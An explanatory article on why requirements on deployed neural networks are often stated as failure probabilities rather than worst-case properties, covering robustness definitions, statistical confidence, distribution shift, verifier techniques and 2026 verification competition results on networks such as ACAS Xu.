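# Why requirements on deployed neural networks are often stated and checked as probabilities, not as properties that hold for every input

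## What is the difference between a worst-case property and a probabilistic guarantee?

The designers of a neural network choose a structure of simple arithmetic operations, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers in it (the weights) until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Such networks are used to read road signs, grade medical scans and, in one much-studied case, advise aircraft how to avoid each other. Anyone who deploys a network for such tasks has to state what it must do and produce evidence that it does. Engineers write these requirements in two forms. A worst-case property must hold for every input in a defined set, while a probabilistic guarantee limits how often the network may fail over the inputs it will receive. The two forms require different evidence, and the same network can satisfy one and fail the other.

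After training, a neural network's weights no longer change, so the network is a fixed function f that takes a list of real numbers and returns another list. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) starts with a network that has one input and one output and computes f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1). A network that reads handwritten digits is much larger but is also a fixed function. It takes 784 numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel, and returns a score for each possible digit. Its answer is the digit with the highest score, and it always gives the same answer for the same image.

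A *specification* is a statement of what a system must do, precise enough to check the system against. It can cover the whole task of a program that computes factorials, but usually not the whole task of a neural network. Albarghouthi points out that nobody can define mathematically what it is to recognise a cat, which is why people train networks for such work. Engineers can still specify part of the behaviour they want, for instance that a network should still classify a photograph of a dog as a dog when the photograph is made slightly brighter.

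### Requirements on every input

A *worst-case property* is a statement that must hold for every input in a defined set. Its general form is

∀x: P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x)).

A worst-case property requires that, for every input x that meets condition P, the output f(x) meets condition Q. P picks out the inputs that matter and Q describes acceptable outputs. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the form that current tools typically handle, mostly with P and Q built from linear inequalities. A single counterexample, an input that meets P but whose output breaks Q, refutes the property. Albarghouthi's smallest example is a function that adds 1 to its input, with the requirement that any x up to 0.1 should give a result of at most 1. The input 0.1 gives 1.1, so the property is false, even though every x at or below 0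 meets the requirement.

The commonest instance is *local robustness*: no perturbation of size at most r changes the network's answer on one given input x₀. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, write it, with r for the size, as

∀x: ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ r ⇒ f(x) = f(x₀),

where ‖x − x₀‖ measures the distance between two inputs and f(x) stands for the answer the network gives. Take x₀ to be one scanned image of a 7, with brightness running from 0 to 1, and let r = 0.1 limit the change in any single pixel. The property then covers infinitely many altered images, all of them versions of that one 7. A different 7 needs a proof of its own.

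A program that attempts such proofs, called a *verifier*, uses a network's weights to try to prove a stated property or find a counterexample. It cannot run f on infinitely many inputs, so it calculates with whole ranges at once. In the toy network above, if x is between 0 and 1, then 2x + 1 is between 1 and 3. The max leaves that range unchanged, so no input between 0 and 1 can push the output above 3. This technique is called interval arithmetic, and *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) explains how verifiers build on it. The calculated ranges can be too wide. A network that computes x − x always returns 0, but for x between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic treats the two terms as unrelated and gives a range from −1 to 1. The verifier then has to split the inputs into smaller ranges and try again, or give up without a verdict.

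A verifier can give up on a property and still be *sound*, which means it never declares a property proved when it is false. But a verifier that is sound in theory may not be sound for a deployed network, because computers round numbers. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks whose behavior depends on the order and precision of the rounded operations, and used them to mislead every verifier they tested.

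### Requirements on how often

The probabilistic form keeps P and Q and replaces "for all x" with a count of how much the exceptions weigh. That takes one more ingredient, the *input distribution* D: how likely each input is to occur in use, or in the sample that stands in for use. The *failure probability* p is the probability that an input drawn from D makes the network violate the requirement:

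p = Pr over x drawn from D of [P(x) holds and Q(f(x)) does not].

A *probabilistic requirement* is the demand that p ≤ ε, where ε is the largest failure probability allowed.

A network with no randomness in it can still have a probability of failing, because the input it receives is random. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, hold the network and the criterion for a violation fixed and define p as an integral, the total probability that D assigns to the inputs on which the network fails. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, interprets p as the share of failures in an endless run of independent draws. Some networks also randomise internally, and *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020) allows these, provided that no answer depends on earlier inputs. The failure probability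 then covers both the random choice of input and the network's internal randomness.

A network can violate a worst-case property and still meet a probabilistic guarantee. Suppose the input is a pair of numbers, each between 0 and 1, and D is uniform over the square of possible inputs, so the probability that an input falls in any region equals that region's area. The network violates its requirement only when both numbers are below 0.001. The worst-case property is false, because the network fails at the point (0.0005, 0.0005), for example. The failure probability is the area of the region where the network fails, 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001, or one in a million. If the requirement allows a failure probability of up to ε = 0.00001, the network meets it, with a failure probability one tenth of the limit.

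If a worst-case property holds on a set, then the probability of a violation, p, is 0 for any distribution over that set, as *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023) states. The converse does not always hold, because under a uniform distribution, violations that occur only along a single line have zero area and therefore zero probability, but are still counterexamples. Webb and colleagues are therefore nearly right to treat p = 0 as the counterpart of a formally verified network.

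What D ranges over varies from one author to the next, and a phrase like "99.9% robust" is ambiguous until someone settles it. Zhao separates a local version, in which D generates random perturbations of size at most r around one input, from a version that averages the local figure over all the inputs the model may receive. Mangal and colleagues draw pairs of inputs instead. They require that

Pr(‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ k‖x′ − x‖, given ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r) ≥ 1 − ε,

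so that when two inputs from D happen to lie within r of each other, their outputs differ by at most k times as much, with probability at least 1 − ε. Here f(x) is the list of scores, since a distance between bare labels would mean little. A network could do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

D also differs from the *operational design domain*, the described range of conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as motorway driving in daylight. That range might include light rain and exclude snow, but it doesn't specify what fraction of the camera's images will show rain, and p depends on that fraction. Zhao calls such frequencies the operational profile, a term from software reliability engineering. They are hard to obtain. Cordeiro and colleagues note that in most cases there is no precise mathematical definition of the inputs a network will encounter. Mangal and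 colleagues expect D to be usually unknown and suggest proving the property for some standard distribution instead. They think this still gives useful information, and it may, but the resulting bound is for the standard distribution rather than for D.

### How often the network fails, and how often the test misleads

When engineers estimate p by running the network on a sample, a second probability comes in, and readers often confuse it with ε. Take the limit ε = 0.00001 again and a simple test: draw 100,000 inputs from D, run the network on each, and pass it if none fails. A network whose true p lies just above the limit ought not to pass. About 37% of the time it will, because no failing input happens to turn up among the 100,000. That figure is α, the chance that the test wrongly passes a network. (A much worse network slips through far less often; α describes the hardest case, the one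 right at the limit.)

The *confidence level*, 1 − α, is how often the statistical procedure gives a correct bound when repeated. Here it is only about 63%. The network's success rate is a separate quantity, about 99.999% in this example. Drawing three times as many inputs would lower α to about 5% without changing the network. Even then, 95% confidence would not mean a 95% chance that this particular p is below ε, because p is a fixed number and only the sample is random.

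In *SAVER*, a toolbox for checks of this type (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues, 2024), the user sets the two quantities separately, under different letters. In one example, the network's output must land in a target region with probability 0.999, and the confidence in that conclusion must also be 0.999. Reporting the outcome as "99.9% guaranteed" would omit one of the two numbers, and readers couldn't tell which.

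### Three kinds of result

*Quantitative verification* means computing or bounding the probability that a property holds, instead of deciding whether it always holds. One reason to do this is that a yes-or-no verdict does not measure the proportion of inputs that fail (Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, 2019, *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming*). There are therefore three kinds of result to distinguish: a verdict on whether the property always holds, a bound on the proportion of failures that rests on a proof, and a bound that rests on a sample.

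A proof for all inputs establishes the worst-case property. It requires the set of inputs that P describes, but no probability distribution over them. No such proof can exist for the toy network on the unit square, because the property is false.

A verifier can still prove a bound on p there. Suppose it checks the square piece by piece and proves that every violation lies within a corner with sides of 0.002. This does not locate the true bad region, which is smaller, but it shows that p is at most 0.002 × 0.002 = 0.000004, below the limit of 0.00001. The verifier took no samples, so there is no α to report. Fazlyab and colleagues similarly enclose a known share of the input probability in an ellipsoid and prove that every point inside it leads to a safe output, so the network is safe with at least that probability. Boetius and colleagues compute a lower and an upper bound on the probability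 and tighten both by splitting the input space further. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses samples to decide where to split but still gives a guaranteed range for the probability of safe behaviour.

A statistical bound on p has the form "p ≤ ε with confidence 1 − α". The tester only needs to run the network on inputs drawn from D, and can ignore the weights. Boetius and colleagues call such methods "probably sound" because their proofs are valid only with a probability fixed in advance. They prefer bounds that hold with certainty for high-risk uses.

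Both the proved bound and the statistical bound hold only for inputs drawn from D. Suppose someone installs the toy network behind a faulty sensor that, once in every hundred readings, sends both numbers close to zero and so into the bad corner. The failure probability in use is now at least 0.01, a thousand times the limit. The weights are unchanged, and the proof that p ≤ 0.000004 is still valid for uniform inputs. This is called *distribution shift*, a difference between the inputs a network was tested on and those it meets in use. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, warns that the assumed distributions may not hold in practice and that methods built on them are brittle when the inputs shift. A proof for every point of the square would have covered the faulty sensor as well, because its readings are still points of the square. A higher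 confidence level would not have helped, because it only reduces the risk of being misled by an unlucky sample from D. A tester who kept drawing uniform inputs would pass the network exactly as often with the fault as without it.

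## Why can many requirements not be stated as properties that hold for every input?

A worst-case proof needs no input distribution and stays valid when the inputs shift within the set it covers, so engineers should have a reason to ask for a probability instead. In *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling*, Mangal, Nori and Orso hypothesize that correctness properties covering a network's whole input space should be probabilistic. They also hypothesize that testers can check such properties by sampling, helped by symbolic techniques, which calculate with whole sets of inputs as interval arithmetic does.

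They argue for the first hypothesis partly on the grounds that training involves random choices, so a trained network is very unlikely to behave correctly on every input. Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019) argue similarly in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications* that a few violating inputs are to be expected and that the useful question is how many there are. This argument is weak because it gives a reason to expect networks to violate worst-case properties, not a reason to think those properties can't be stated. Human programmers also make unpredictable mistakes, and people still write specifications that cover every input to their programs.

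Some requirements describe a population of inputs and have no meaning for a single input. Others depend on a concept, such as "pedestrian", that nobody can define in terms of pixel values. Others are easy to write down, but no useful network satisfies them.

### Requirements about a population

Suppose a network must classify 99% of road images correctly. On any one image the network is either right or wrong, so the 99% figure has no meaning for a single image. "The network is right on every image" is a statement about every input, but it requires 100% accuracy.

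A requirement such as at least 90% accuracy cannot be stated in the form ∀x: P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x)), whatever P and Q are, because accuracy depends on how often each kind of input occurs. Suppose a network is right on every daytime image and wrong on every night image. Its accuracy is 99% if 1% of the images in use are night images, and 50% if half of them are. The requirement is therefore met in the first case but not in the second, while any statement of that form is either true in both cases or false in both, since its truth does not depend on these frequencies.

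A detector's *miss rate* is the share of the things it should report that it fails to report. A requirement that limits misses has to specify which set of images it applies to. Suppose pedestrians appear in 1% of camera images and the detector misses the pedestrian in one in ten of those images. The failure probability p is then 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 over all images, which may look acceptable, but it is 0.1 over the images that contain a pedestrian.

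Equal treatment can be stated as a property that holds for every input or as a requirement on probabilities. *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems* (Seshia, 2021) separates fairness for individuals, where similar people should get similar results, from fairness for groups, where the probability of a result should not depend on certain features. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) gives an individual fairness property that requires f(x) = f(x′) for every pair of inputs x and x′ that differ only in a sensitive feature such as sex. A single pair can refute this property. Group fairness compares rates, so if a lender's network approved 60% of men and 40% of women, no single application would reveal the difference. A network that ignores sex and relies on income could satisfy the pairwise property and still approve the two groups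 at different rates.

The argument is conclusive for requirements about populations, whether the system is a neural network or a hand-written spam filter, which also has a miss rate. It doesn't cover a network's other requirements, which may still need to hold for every input.

### Concepts that nobody can define in pixels

The requirement "the car must brake whenever a pedestrian is in its path" covers every input, but a verifier needs the condition P, that a pedestrian is in the car's path, as a formula over the numbers that the network receives. Nobody has a formula that separates images with a pedestrian from images without one. Albarghouthi makes this point about recognising cats, and Xie and colleagues make it about stop signs.

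Mangal and colleagues write that people use neural networks "exactly when" logical specifications of correctness are unavailable, though they accept partial specifications. For instance, if a lender's network takes income and age as inputs, conditions on those inputs are easy to write.

Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues (2025), in *RBT4DNN*, consider the requirement that if a vehicle is within 10 metres, in front and in the same lane, the network shall not accelerate. The condition on the output is simply that acceleration is at most 0. The condition on the input is harder to state. Each input is a colour image of 900 by 256 pixels, or a list of 691,200 numbers, and the condition has to pick out all the images that show such a vehicle, for every type of vehicle, lane marking and light.

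The definition of the probability p contains the same P and Q, so a formula for P is still missing, but testers can estimate p without one. A verifier needs a formula because it has to reason about infinitely many images, while a tester with a finite sample can ask people to judge whether P holds for each image. These labels replace the formula, and mistakes in them affect the estimate.

Labelling errors can be larger than the quantity being measured. Suppose a detector misses 0.1% of pedestrians, and 0.5% of the test images labelled "pedestrian" contain none. If the detector correctly reports nothing on those images, the tester counts each of them as a miss. The measured miss rate is 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.001, or about 0.6%, six times the true rate. Labelling errors can also make the measured rate too low. If the labellers and the detector both overlook a pedestrian in deep shadow, the tester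 doesn't count the miss. Testing on more images labelled by the same people doesn't remove either kind of error.

This argument shows only that a formula is missing, and several researchers have looked for a substitute that keeps the specification formal. Seshia asks how to specify "a car" and answers by writing the specification for the whole vehicle instead of the network. For an automatic emergency brake, the specification is that the distance between the vehicle and any object must always stay above a minimum. This is easy to formalise because it refers to distances, not pixels, and a simulator can check it because it tracks the position of every object. Working from the whole system also shows which errors matter. Seshia gives an example of a misclassified image that does not matter for braking and another that is a real hazard. This approach requires a model of the car and its surroundings,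 and the results are only as good as the match between simulated and real camera images.

Seshia also defines *semantic robustness*, which compares scenes instead of pixels. A renderer R turns a scene description s into an image. If two descriptions s and s′ are close, the network's outputs on R(s) and R(s′) must also be close. P is now a formula over scene descriptions, but the property covers only scenes that R can draw. Seshia recommends combining true-or-false specifications with quantitative ones, and presents Scenic, a programming language for defining distributions over scenes.

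Xie and colleagues put a second neural network into the specification. They train a network g to detect stop signs and then require that

∀x: g(x) = "yes" ⇒ f(x) = "decelerate".

A verifier can work with this because g uses the same kind of arithmetic as f. The researchers ran 2,200 verification tasks on very small networks that read handwritten digits or traffic signs. For the digits, the verifier found counterexamples in every task except one, which ran out of time. For the traffic signs, it proved that whenever the specialised detector recognised a given sign, the main classifier agreed, but it found counterexamples to the other two properties tested. The researchers suspect that the proofs succeeded because the images were only 16 by 16 pixels.

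The value of such a proof depends on g. If the property holds, f can fail to brake at a stop sign only where g overlooks the sign, so the miss rate of f is at most that of g. But engineers must still measure g's miss rate on labelled images, and if g misses 2% of stop signs, the proof shows only that f misses at most 2%. The two networks may also fail on the same images, so Xie and colleagues advise training g on different data and preferably giving it a different structure. In its summary of this work, *Neuro Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, appliedAI adds that defining, training and verifying the reference networks is itself a challenge.

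The same method can limit a proof to realistic inputs. Verifiers often find counterexamples that don't resemble anything a camera would record, and Xie and colleagues consider these of little value. So they add an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its own input, which tends to do badly on unfamiliar images. The property then applies only to inputs that the autoencoder reproduces well. This replaces the input distribution with a set of allowed images, and how often each image occurs no longer matters.

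Mozumder and colleagues keep the requirement in words and generate test images to match. They label training images with phrases from a fixed vocabulary, such as "in the same lane", and use the labelled images to adapt a general text-to-image model. Without this adaptation, the model produced images with cars driving in the wrong direction and a shifted camera angle. They then use the adapted model to generate images that meet the condition, run the network on them and check that acceleration is at most 0. They tried the method on 23 requirements across four datasets.

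The wording was also chosen to make failures unambiguous. Virginia's traffic code forbids following another vehicle too closely, and 10 metres is closer than any of the usual rules of thumb permit, so any violation of the requirement is also a violation of the law. A single violation refutes the requirement, just as a counterexample refutes a worst-case property, provided that the generated image shows what the words describe, which it often but not always does. Passing every test proves nothing about images that were not generated. The share of failures also doesn't estimate p, because how often each scene appears in the tests depends on the image generator, not on how often it occurs on the road.

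Each of these methods replaces the formula with a simulator, a second network or an image generator, and errors in the replacement affect the result much as labelling errors affect a sample.

### A property that every useful network violates

Local robustness concerns one given input. *Global robustness* makes the same demand around every input at once:

∀x, x′: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ r ⇒ f(x) = f(x′),

where f(x) is the network's answer. Take a network with two classes, A and B, whose input is a single number x between 0 and 1. It gives class A the score 1 − x and class B the score x, so it answers A below 0.5 and B from 0.5 upwards. The inputs 0.499 and 0.501 are 0.002 apart and get different answers. For r = 0.01, the network is not globally robust.

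Every other network that gives at least two different answers fails too, provided that the permitted inputs form one connected range, such as all possible pixel values. If you move from an input with answer A to an input with answer B in steps no longer than r, the answer changes during at least one step, and the two ends of that step violate the property. Mangal and colleagues make the weaker claim that most real-world networks are likely to violate global robustness.

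The proposed replacement, *probabilistic robustness*, requires that, with probability at least 1 − ε, two close inputs drawn from D get outputs at most k times as far apart as the inputs (a Lipschitz condition). Unlike global robustness, this definition limits the change in the scores instead of requiring equal answers, and it allows exceptions.

In the two-class example, either change is enough by itself. Each score changes by exactly as much as the input does, so if the distance between outputs is the largest change in any score, the Lipschitz condition with k = 1 holds for every pair of inputs and needs no probability. Alternatively, one can still require equal answers but permit exceptions. If D is uniform, two inputs within 0.01 of each other fall on opposite sides of 0.5 about 0.5% of the time, so the network passes with ε = 0.01. The Lipschitz condition needs a probability when an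 engineer sets k low and the scores change faster than k allows in a few places.

To check the definition, Mangal and colleagues join two copies of the network into one that takes a pair of inputs. They compute a region that contains all the violating pairs, then sample inside it to estimate the total probability of those pairs. They had not yet tested the method on real networks when they published it. The definition is hard to use in practice because two road photographs drawn independently from D will almost never lie within a small distance r of each other, which leaves very few pairs for an estimate. Mangal and colleagues limit the definition to settings without an attacker, since an attacker would look for the pairs that straddle a boundary.

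Other researchers keep "for all" and exempt the inputs near a boundary. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) defines the network's confidence in a class as the score of that class minus the highest score of any other. (This confidence is unrelated to the statistical confidence level 1 − α.) The network's answer must stay the same under perturbation only where this confidence reaches a chosen threshold. In the two-class example, a threshold of 0.1 exempts the inputs between 0.45 and 0.55. A change of at most 0.01 cannot move any remaining input across 0.5. The weakened property therefore holds for every input it covers and needs no distribution D, and the network still distinguishes A from B.

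*Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) extends the idea to fairness, treating fairness and robustness as one property of pairs of inputs. According to *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026), the earlier version is still too strict because it counts a close pair of inputs as a violation when one gets a confident answer and the other gets a different, low-confidence one. The 2026 paper proposes a symmetric version that counts a pair as a violation only when both answers have high confidence.

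The argument from global robustness therefore rules out only one formula, and using a probability is only one way to repair it. The confidence-based repair guarantees nothing for the inputs it exempts and does not show how common they are. A network whose confidence never reaches the threshold would satisfy the property even if it were not robust anywhere. To learn how much of the network's use a proof covers, an engineer has to estimate the probability that an input drawn from D reaches the threshold.

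### What engineers write in practice

There is little evidence on how often real requirements contain probabilities. For *Exploring Requirement Specification for Software that Learns*, a talk linked to NASA, Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2024) reviewed the literature and worked with developers on a NASA project in which a neural network guides an aircraft along a runway. They also analysed 770 requirements from missions and industrial case studies that use AI components, and condensed them into 14 patterns. They report that requirements for learning systems often contain probabilities, as in "robot shall correctly identify rocks with 80% accuracy". Most of the requirements they collected use probabilities, they say, but they give no count.

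*Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) gives counts for a later but less representative collection of 391 requirements, gathered to test an extension of NASA's requirement-writing tool. Of these, 370 came from collections of probabilistic requirements, so they cannot show how common such requirements are. The other 21 came from the aerospace company RTX and concern a system that helps an aircraft to taxi, take off and land. Nineteen of these are probabilistic, but all 21 concern a single system, and RTX wanted them in order to check a probabilistic model.

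Both publications also contain requirements without exceptions. The 2024 talk gives two requirements for TaxiNet, a network that estimates an aircraft's position on the runway from camera images. The aircraft must stay within a set distance of the centre line 95% of the time and on the runway 100% of the time. The table shows whether the three arguments apply to some of the published requirements and to global robustness.

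| Requirement | Can it cover every input? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| At least Y% accuracy on test data | No | It describes a population |
| Correct identification of rocks with 80% accuracy | No | It describes a population, and "rock" has no definition in pixels |
| Detection of an obstruction on the runway at the next time step, with probability above 0.99 | In words, if "always" replaces 0.99 | A formula over camera images is missing |
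| The aircraft never leaves the sides of the runway | Yes, for the whole aircraft | It concerns position, not pixels |
| The network's output angle lies between −90 and 90 degrees | Yes | It needs no concept beyond the output itself |
| Global robustness | Yes, but every useful network violates it | It needs exceptions, set by probability or by confidence |

The three arguments do not explain why the runway obstruction requirement is probabilistic. An engineer could have required detection every time, but whoever wrote the requirement chose a probability of 0.99, which allows exceptions. The missing definition of an obstruction does not force that choice, because the probabilistic version needs the same definition. Baluta and colleagues observe that designers of such systems often claim only that a property holds with high probability. For requirements like this one, the use of a probability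 has to be justified by what the network can achieve, what anyone can prove about it, or how many failures the aircraft can tolerate.

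## How far do worst-case proofs reach on the networks people deploy?

Even when an engineer can state a property for every input, they still have to prove that the network satisfies it. Current verifiers can do this for some networks with more than a hundred million weights, but they often run out of time on others with fewer than a hundred thousand. Following a verifier through a small proof helps explain why.

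### How a verifier works

Most networks that verifiers handle consist largely of ReLU (rectified linear unit) neurons. Each one multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results to get a total z, and outputs max(0, z), which is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. If z is never negative on the inputs in question, the neuron always outputs z, and if z is never positive, it always outputs 0. Both cases are easy to calculate with. The difficulty comes from *undecided* neurons, whose z might have either sign.

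Suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1, two neurons a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, x − 0.5), and the output y = a − 2b. The property to prove is y ≤ 0.6, which is true because y peaks at 0.5, when x = 0.5.

The verifier first bounds each neuron's range. Here a lies between 0 and 1 and b between 0 and 0.5, so interval arithmetic gives y ≤ 1, which is too loose.

It then relaxes the undecided neurons by replacing the bent graph of each ReLU with straight-line limits. For a, these are a ≥ 0, a ≥ x and a ≤ (x + 1)/2, where the last limit comes from the line joining the two ends of the graph. For b, the limits b ≥ 0 and b ≥ x − 0.5 are enough. Unlike plain intervals, these limits relate a and b to x. The highest y they allow is 0.75, which is better but still above 0.6.

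So the verifier splits on the sign of x, which determines whether neuron a is active. If x is negative, both neurons output 0 and y = 0. Otherwise a = x exactly, and the limits keep y at or below 0.5. The property holds in both cases, which completes the proof.

On a larger network, the verifier recalculates the bounds after each split and splits again on another undecided neuron wherever they are still too loose. It stops when it has proved every case, found a counterexample or run out of time. This procedure is called branch and bound. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the field's last two annual competitions, runs it on graphics processors and adjusts the slopes of the straight lines to tighten the bounds. According to its developers, whose account appears in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), also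 discarding settled parts of the input range early cut the total running time by more than half on one kind of control problem.

Every split turns one case into two, so n undecided neurons can lead to 2ⁿ cases. That is about a billion cases for 30 neurons and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300. The bounds usually settle a case long before every neuron in it has a known sign, but nothing guarantees this.

There is a theoretical reason to expect that no refinement will remove the problem. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, credit Katz and colleagues (2017) with showing that verifying neural network properties is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is quick to check by running the network on it. But a method that could always quickly find a counterexample, or show that none exists, would also give a fast way to solve a large family of other problems for which nobody has a fast general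 method.

One problem in that family is deciding whether a logical formula can be true. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe test problems that turn such formulas into ReLU networks, with one input between 0 and 1 for each variable. The condition "A or B or C", for example, can become a neuron max(0, 1 − A − B − C), which outputs 1 if all three variables are 0 and 0 if at least one is 1. Other neurons rule out inputs strictly between 0 and 1. A counterexample for the network is then an assignment of 0s and 1s that makes the formula true.

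Four verifiers nevertheless settled all 100 of these problems, which had up to 100 variables. NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases as problems grow, so it doesn't set a number of neurons beyond which proofs become infeasible.

### Collision avoidance, where proof fits

ACAS Xu is a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its designers computed the best advice for each situation and stored it in a table. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that even a heavily reduced version of that table takes more than 2 gigabytes, while a current flight computer may have 512 megabytes of memory. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table in less space.

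This research version has 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude. Each network has 300 neurons. The five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the speeds of both aircraft. The five possible outputs are strong left, weak left, weak right, strong right and "clear of conflict".

The engineers who designed the software could write properties directly in terms of these inputs. Cordeiro and colleagues describe Property 3 as requiring that, if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft, the network will not advise "clear of conflict". A verifier can check this as a range for each of the five inputs and a comparison between the outputs. Nobody has to define "intruder" in pixels, and the property covers a whole region of possible encounters rather than only those close to one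 recorded encounter.

Cordeiro and colleagues count nine such properties, and the competition uses ten. Four of the ten apply to all 45 networks and six apply to a single network each, making 186 network-property pairs. In the original experiments, verification took from seconds to days, and some runs did not finish. In 2026, three verifiers settled all 186 pairs with a limit of 116 seconds per pair. They proved that the property holds for 139 pairs and found counterexamples for the other 47.

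MathWorks' *Define and Verify AI Constituent Requirements for ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, a worked example for engineers, gives one of the counterexamples. Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never be the least likely choice when the intruder is distant and much slower. In the counterexample, the intruder flies at less than a twentieth of the aircraft's own speed, and one of the networks ranks "clear of conflict" as least likely. A test on random encounters might never have found this case. But a counterexample doesn't show how often such encounters happen or whether the resulting advice would be dangerous.

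### What verifiers can prove in 2026

The 2026 competition had 3,373 problems in its main track, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. Every verifier ran on rented hardware of equal cost, with at most one graphics processor. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 problems (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. A deliberately simple entrant, which searches for counterexamples and computes relaxed bounds but never splits, proved 544. Splitting accounts for much of that difference, though α,β-CROWN has other refinements.

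The 94% does not describe deployed networks in general. Almost a third of the problems come from one set with very small networks, where α,β-CROWN solved every problem. It solved 91% of the remaining problems. The results for individual sets, taken from Ladner and colleagues, vary much more.

| Networks | Weights and other parameters | Inputs | Inputs the property covers | Time limit per problem | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
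|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 each | 5 | Ranges of all five inputs | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Synthetic "lattice" networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | A whole square | About 10 minutes | 32 of 32 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | One image with changes to between one pixel and all of them | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |
| Indoor object classifiers | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | One view with tiny camera movements, such as 0.01 mm | About 3.5 minutes | 99 of 100 |
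| Classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | One image with small changes to its pixels | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | One image, each pixel changed by up to 1/255 of its range | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with mostly two-valued weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | One image, r from 1 to 15 | 8 minutes | 36 of 45, all counterexamples |

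Levy and Perl write that NP-completeness makes formal verification intractable for networks of more than a few thousand neurons. The results for VGG-16 contradict this as a general rule, as do those for a set of image generators with up to 68 million parameters, where α,β-CROWN solved 20 of 21 problems. The 68 million figure can't be compared directly with a limit stated in neurons, though, because a network of that size may have far fewer neurons than parameters. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons but about 13,000 parameters, since every connection between two neurons has its own weight.

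The difficulty of a proof depends less on the total number of neurons than on how many are undecided, meaning that their sign can change within the allowed inputs. That number depends on the property as well as the network. The image generators have only five inputs and the lattice networks two, so a verifier can cut the input range into small pieces. VGG-16 has a huge number of inputs, but if a property lets only a single pixel change, most neurons keep their sign and the verifier has few neurons to split on.

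The vision transformers are shallow and narrow because their creators wanted to make them easier to verify. They are still hard to verify because transformers contain operations that straight lines approximate less closely than they approximate a ReLU. No verifier proved any of the properties for the traffic-sign networks.

Two further results in the same competition show that the difficulty of a proof depends on more than the network's size. A program called ReluSplitter rewrites a network to compute the same function with more undecided neurons, which makes the same property harder to prove. Training also affects difficulty. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, trained pairs of image classifiers, one wider than the other, with methods meant to make proofs easier. At r = 2/255, with 1,000 seconds allowed per image, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 14.3% of the test images for the wide network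 and 6.6% for the narrow one. At r = 8/255, with networks trained for that r, the figure was 1.3% for both.

The percentages in the table are not comparable across rows because researchers chose the problems in different ways. For the vision transformers, they removed images that a quick method could verify, which lowers the score. They also removed images for which they could find counterexamples. Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 of these problems. This result is somewhat doubtful because ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other sets, and false proofs are hard to detect in a set with almost no known counterexamples.

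The evidence supports Levy and Perl better on the largest systems now in use. None of the competition's networks is a large language model. The set with the very small networks uses questions to chatbots, such as whether they are human, but a separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The verifier then checks a classifier with about 4,000 parameters that takes 30 of those numbers as input. The proof covers every point in a box around a sentence's known rewordings, but it doesn't guarantee that the language model will place a new rewording inside the box.

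### What a finished proof leaves open

A verifier needs the network's weights. Levy and Perl regard this as an insurmountable barrier for proprietary models, which companies usually offer without access to their internals. The developer has the weights, however, so the barrier affects only outsiders such as regulators, customers and independent testers.

Most proofs also ignore rounding, because they treat the network as a function on real numbers, while computers use floating-point arithmetic. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0 because rounding drops the 1, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. Two processors that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore produce different results.

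This has caused trouble in the competition. In earlier years the organisers allowed a small tolerance when they checked counterexamples, so the rules could accept both one verifier's proof of a property and another's counterexample to it. In 2026 the organisers ran each counterexample on one fixed software version and required the input to meet its condition exactly. If the output broke the property only within a margin of 0.0001, the verifier that found the counterexample kept its points, but the counterexample could not overrule another verifier's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases may still give different results on another implementation.

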